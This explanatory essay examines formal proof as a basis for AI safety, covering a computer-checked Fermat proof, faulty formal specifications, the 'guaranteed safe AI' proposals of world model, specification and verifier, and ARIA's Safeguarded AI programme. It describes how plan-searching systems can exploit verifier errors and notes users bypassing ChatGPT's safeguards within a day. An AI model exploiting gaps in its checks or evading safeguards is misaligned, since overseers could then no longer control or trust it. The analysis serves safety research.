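A theorem in pure mathematics leaves much less to trust. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Yet the statement fits on one line:

∀ a, b, c, n ∈ ℕ: if a, b, c > 0 and n > 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

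As with any theorem checked in Lean, a reader still has to judge whether the statement means what it should, but this one involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. The theorem is about the numbers themselves, so it also needs no model of a processor, which might differ from the real machine.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, note that a proof checker can't determine whether the formal model of a piece of software matches its code, or whether the specification matches what people want. For a theorem like Fermat's, only the second question remains, and the answer is easy to see, but most formal statements are harder to judge.

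In one example of how a formal statement can go wrong, someone deliberately makes the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. A language model trained to translate mathematics into Lean turned the claim into a statement that required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and anything follows from it. Lean will accept a proof of the false claim for the same reason that a contradictory safety policy lets every program run.

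In the study behind this example, every specially trained translator tested made such silent changes, and the translators that were best at handling correct statements made the most. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that wrote graduate-level statements in Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% meant what they were supposed to. In a study of software specifications, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the bad ones.

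An overseer can catch an impossible premise by asking for an example that satisfies it, but that wouldn't catch a possible statement about the wrong thing. When one team asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a widely used database, Claude essentially reproduced a model from a research paper on the method etcd uses. The model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Formal models written by leading language models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the software. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the formal model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, which can reveal a mismatch but can't prove that there is none.

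## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs about a model of the world

A proof about a program doesn't cover what happens outside the computer. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed extending proof-carrying code to machines that act in the world. Powerful chips would run a program only if it came with a proof that it obeys agreed rules. Drones, laboratory equipment and chip factories would contain secure hardware that checks for a proof before allowing an action.

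They borrow a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it by drone. Under their proposal, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each work only if given a proof of safety. AI could write the programs and the proofs, but people would keep control of the specifications and write the proof checker, which can be as short as a few hundred lines.

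*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of such proposals. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro. The AI system can remain a black box, as long as a verifier approves its outputs before they affect anything.

### World model, specification and verifier

Every proposal in the family has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
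- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification and produces a certificate, such as a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

In symbols, let π be the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed and done so far. For each state of the world and each action, the world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It gives a set because the modellers may not know the exact odds. They might know only that a pedestrian will step into the road with a probability between 1% and 5%. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1,

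ψ(π, m)

which could be the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result is in an acceptable range.

Both π and m are mathematical objects, and the real world doesn't appear in the formula. The guarantee therefore holds relative to the world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues write in their main definition. That definition also requires the world model to cover every potential effect that matters to the specification. This requirement is the linking premise, but the verifier doesn't check it, and the formal definition in their appendix omits it. Under the formal definition, a system with a badly wrong world model could still count as guaranteed safe.

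Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator | Causal models that experts have fully audited | A model verified against the laws of physics |
| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
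| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated searches for failures | A proved bound on the probability of failure |

A high level in one row doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, a flawless proof based on a black-box simulator shows only how the AI system would behave in that simulator.

### A heater with a drifting sensor

Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a chemical reactor that must never get hotter than 100°C. Once a second it reads a sensor, and it runs the heater for the next second only if the reading is 95°C or lower. The world model makes four assumptions:

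1. The reactor starts at 100°C or below.
2. The sensor's reading is always within 2°C of the true temperature.
3. The heater raises the temperature by at most 3°C a second.
4. The temperature doesn't rise while the heater is off.

The proof has two cases. If the heater is on, the reading was at most 95°C, so the true temperature was at most 97°C and will be at most 100°C a second later. If the heater is off, the temperature doesn't rise. Since the reactor starts within the limit, it always stays within it.

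A year later, the sensor has aged and reads 10°C too low. When the reactor is at 105°C, the sensor shows 95°C, the heater stays on, and the temperature can reach 108°C. The proof is still valid, because it shows only that the reactor never gets hotter than 100°C if the four assumptions hold. But the second assumption is now false, and checking the proof again wouldn't reveal that.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring a running system for signs that its world model is wrong, with a trusted backup ready to take over. In this model, the reading can't rise by more than 7°C in a second, so a larger jump would be a warning, but a slow drift wouldn't cause one. A second sensor would help, since two sensors that are each within 2°C of the truth can't differ by more than 4°C. If only one has drifted by 10°C, they will differ by about 8°C or more. If both have aged in the same way, their readings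 will agree even though both are wrong.

Modellers can also express their doubts about the world model as a probability. Suppose that at each step, provided the model has been right so far, the chance that it is wrong is at most ε. A policy that provably meets its specification in the model will then meet it in the real world for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, the lower bound is 99.6% for an hour, 92% for a day and 55% for a week. A 99% guarantee for a year would require an ε of about one in three billion. The real reactor may do much better than these bounds. The proof doesn't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it, for example from how often such sensors have failed.

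An estimate based on ordinary operation may be too optimistic for an AI system that searches for plans. Suppose the world model wrongly approves one plan in a thousand, and those plans are unusually fast because they ignore a real physical limit. A system that looks for the fastest approved plan will tend to pick one of them. Training against an imperfect evaluator causes the same problem, but here the search can cause it even if the system was never trained on the verifier's decisions.

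### How strongly the two papers word their conclusions

| | *Provably safe systems* | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* |
|---|---|---|
| What a proof provides | Breaking the rules becomes "provably physically impossible" | A guarantee "with respect to the world model" |
| Whether proof is needed | "The only path to controllable AGI" | The approach "may be necessary" |
| Other safety methods | Valuable but inadequate | Part of a portfolio of complementary methods |
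| Where the gap between model and world appears | In a list of research problems near the end | In the main definition |

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that however intelligent a system becomes, it can't prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They are correct about mathematical falsehoods, but the claim about impossible actions is true only of the system as modelled, just as 108°C was provably impossible only for the modelled reactor. This step in their argument needs the world-model premise, which they don't state there.

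They also use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that safety must be provable. According to the theorem, a statement that is true under every interpretation of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a powerful enough AI system may find out how.

This works for a finite computer that the axioms describe completely, but not for a physical machine, because the axioms may leave out a fact that keeps the machine safe. Without the fourth assumption, for example, nobody could prove that the reactor stays below 100°C, since the axioms would also fit a reactor that heats up by itself, even if the real one never does. A missing proof can therefore mean that the axioms are incomplete rather than that an attack exists.

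Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge the gap between model and world in their list of research problems. They write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, and that a key challenge is to bound the approximation's errors. They also want a formal way to measure how reliable sensors are. The guarantee depends on solving these problems, but someone who read only the title and abstract wouldn't learn that they are unsolved.

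Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish proof from truth. They write that any strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes these assumptions explicit. The phrase "guaranteed safe" is stronger than their definition because it leaves out what the guarantee is relative to. Their suggestion that proof certificates would let rival parties cooperate with minimal trust also goes further than the definition. The parties wouldn't have to trust one another about the proof, but they would have to agree that the world model is good enough.

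### Objection: nobody has a complete model of the world

In a detailed critique of both papers, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that no complete set of symbolic rules describes physics, biology or society. Engineers used formal methods to check that bugs wouldn't make the Perseverance Mars lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so perfect software would still leave a failure rate of roughly 40%.

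Living things are much harder to model than landers. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, for years.

An older objection, raised by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is that a safety proof could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are very accurate in known conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

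The defenders' main reply to Dickson is that a world model can be incomplete without being wrong. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, explains that the model only has to include everything that might really happen, and can include much that won't. It can put a temperature below 50°C without predicting the exact value. It can include a wide range of ways a person might behave, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of them.

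Ammann applies this to viruses. One could model whether any of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. This test would reject some useful gene therapies, but it would be far easier than simulating a body. In Omohundro's even simpler answer, a biosafety board would list safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else.

These replies make the proofs easier, but each leaves part of the problem outside the proof. The safety of the listed sequences depends on the board. Ammann's test covers only one way DNA can do harm, so a sequence that encodes a poison, for example, might pass.

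A model can also be too cautious to be useful. If the reactor's model allowed a sensor error of 10°C, the drifted sensor would no longer invalidate the proof, but the controller would have to switch off the heater at any reading above 87°C. With a sensor that read 10°C too high, the reactor might never get much above 80°C. If the model put no limit on how fast the heater works, the only provably safe controller would never turn it on. One critic, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, doubts that anyone can build models that are both cautious enough and informative enough for the cases that matter.

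### Objection: nobody can measure the starting conditions

Even a perfect model needs data about how things are now. Dickson notes that Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on the state of human cells. Dickson complains that they offer no solution.

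Ammann replies that complete data are needed only for exact predictions. The reactor proof, for instance, assumes only that the temperature starts at 100°C or below. This is a good answer when uncertainty stays bounded or shrinks over time, but in some systems it grows. If an uncertainty doubles every hour, an initial 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten hours and 1,000 after twenty, by which time almost any outcome may be consistent with the model.

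The defenders accept this limit. Ammann considers the approach best suited to fields with solid science and little chaotic behaviour. The defenders also propose guarantees for short periods, after which a system must pass verification again or shut down safely. In one design, an advanced controller may run as long as a simpler backup could still return the machine to safety, so the verifier needs to check only about two steps ahead. The proof then depends on the backup working and on the model correctly predicting when recovery is still possible.

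### Objection: nobody can define harm precisely

Dickson uses misinformation as an example. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, and a developer can't know where a chatbot's answers will end up. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a rule against harmful advice is hard to formalise.

The paper's appendix offers a definition of harm as a starting point. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system offers a patient an appointment in six weeks, which rates 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, when it could have offered one next week, which rates 0.7. The system has harmed the patient if the default is 0.5, but not if it is 0.3. The verifier can apply the definition, but people have to choose the default and the ratings.

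Defenders respond by specifying something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. Ammann says the approach isn't promising for chatbots because ordinary language is too open-ended.

Narrow specifications make proofs possible by leaving out most kinds of harm. As a participant in the online discussion of Dickson's critique observed, it is much easier to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions than to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database.

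### Whether the alternatives are any better

Defenders also argue that other methods provide weaker assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Even good test results support only modest claims. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times per million miles, provided conditions stay the same.

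Proponents of guaranteed safe AI compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for using explicit models. But bridge engineers mostly work with estimates and safety margins, and Dickson accepts estimates but objects to calling them guarantees.

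Ammann answers that guarantees come in degrees, and that a proved bound on a probability falls somewhere between a certainty and a guess. She is right that such a bound is stronger than a test result if the world model is sound. If the model is unsound, the bound could be worse than a properly run test on the real machine, which would have shown that the reactor was overheating.

Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether a proof is about the machine in front of them. The defenders propose cryptographic labels and hardware that detects tampering. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a programme plan from May 2026, still lists this as an open problem.

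### What the projects had delivered by 2026

The largest project under this heading is Safeguarded AI, run by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA has put £59 million into it, according to the project's *Safeguarded AI* web page. Dalrymple was its first director, and Ammann has succeeded him. The original goal was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries with mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying gatekeeper. The University of Oxford reported in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) that nine British teams would develop methods for such guarantees in safety-critical sectors.

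The programme then changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that it no longer made sense to train specialised ones. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its priority. Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

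ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's case for this work, treats it as an open question whether AI-assisted proof can secure industrial software at a useful scale and speed.

ARIA reports more modest progress on physical systems. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. It was still building and testing AI systems with industrial partners. ARIA's page describes no AI system that runs a physical process under a proved bound on harm.

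The strongest results so far are about software, where the world model can be a description of a processor and an operating system. Claude's proofs for 123 libraries are an example, though they weren't part of this programme. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models of the world, and the record to 2026 fits that. But that record is weak evidence that models of physical systems can't work, because ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity.

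Under Ammann's 2026 plan, a planning tool's recommendations would come with guarantees "relative to a formal model". She writes that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, so people need tools for finding hidden assumptions and counterexamples. For subjects such as epidemiology and economics, she suggests that the verifier may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct.

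The critic from the workshop also complained that advocates point to narrow, well-understood settings when arguing that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of general AI when arguing that it is important. Ammann answers that securing power grids, networks and laboratories would limit the damage any AI system could do. This is a reasonable case for the work, but it differs from the safety argument in the 2023 and 2024 papers. A verified firewall can keep an AI attacker out of a power station without any proof that the attacker, or any other AI system, is safe.
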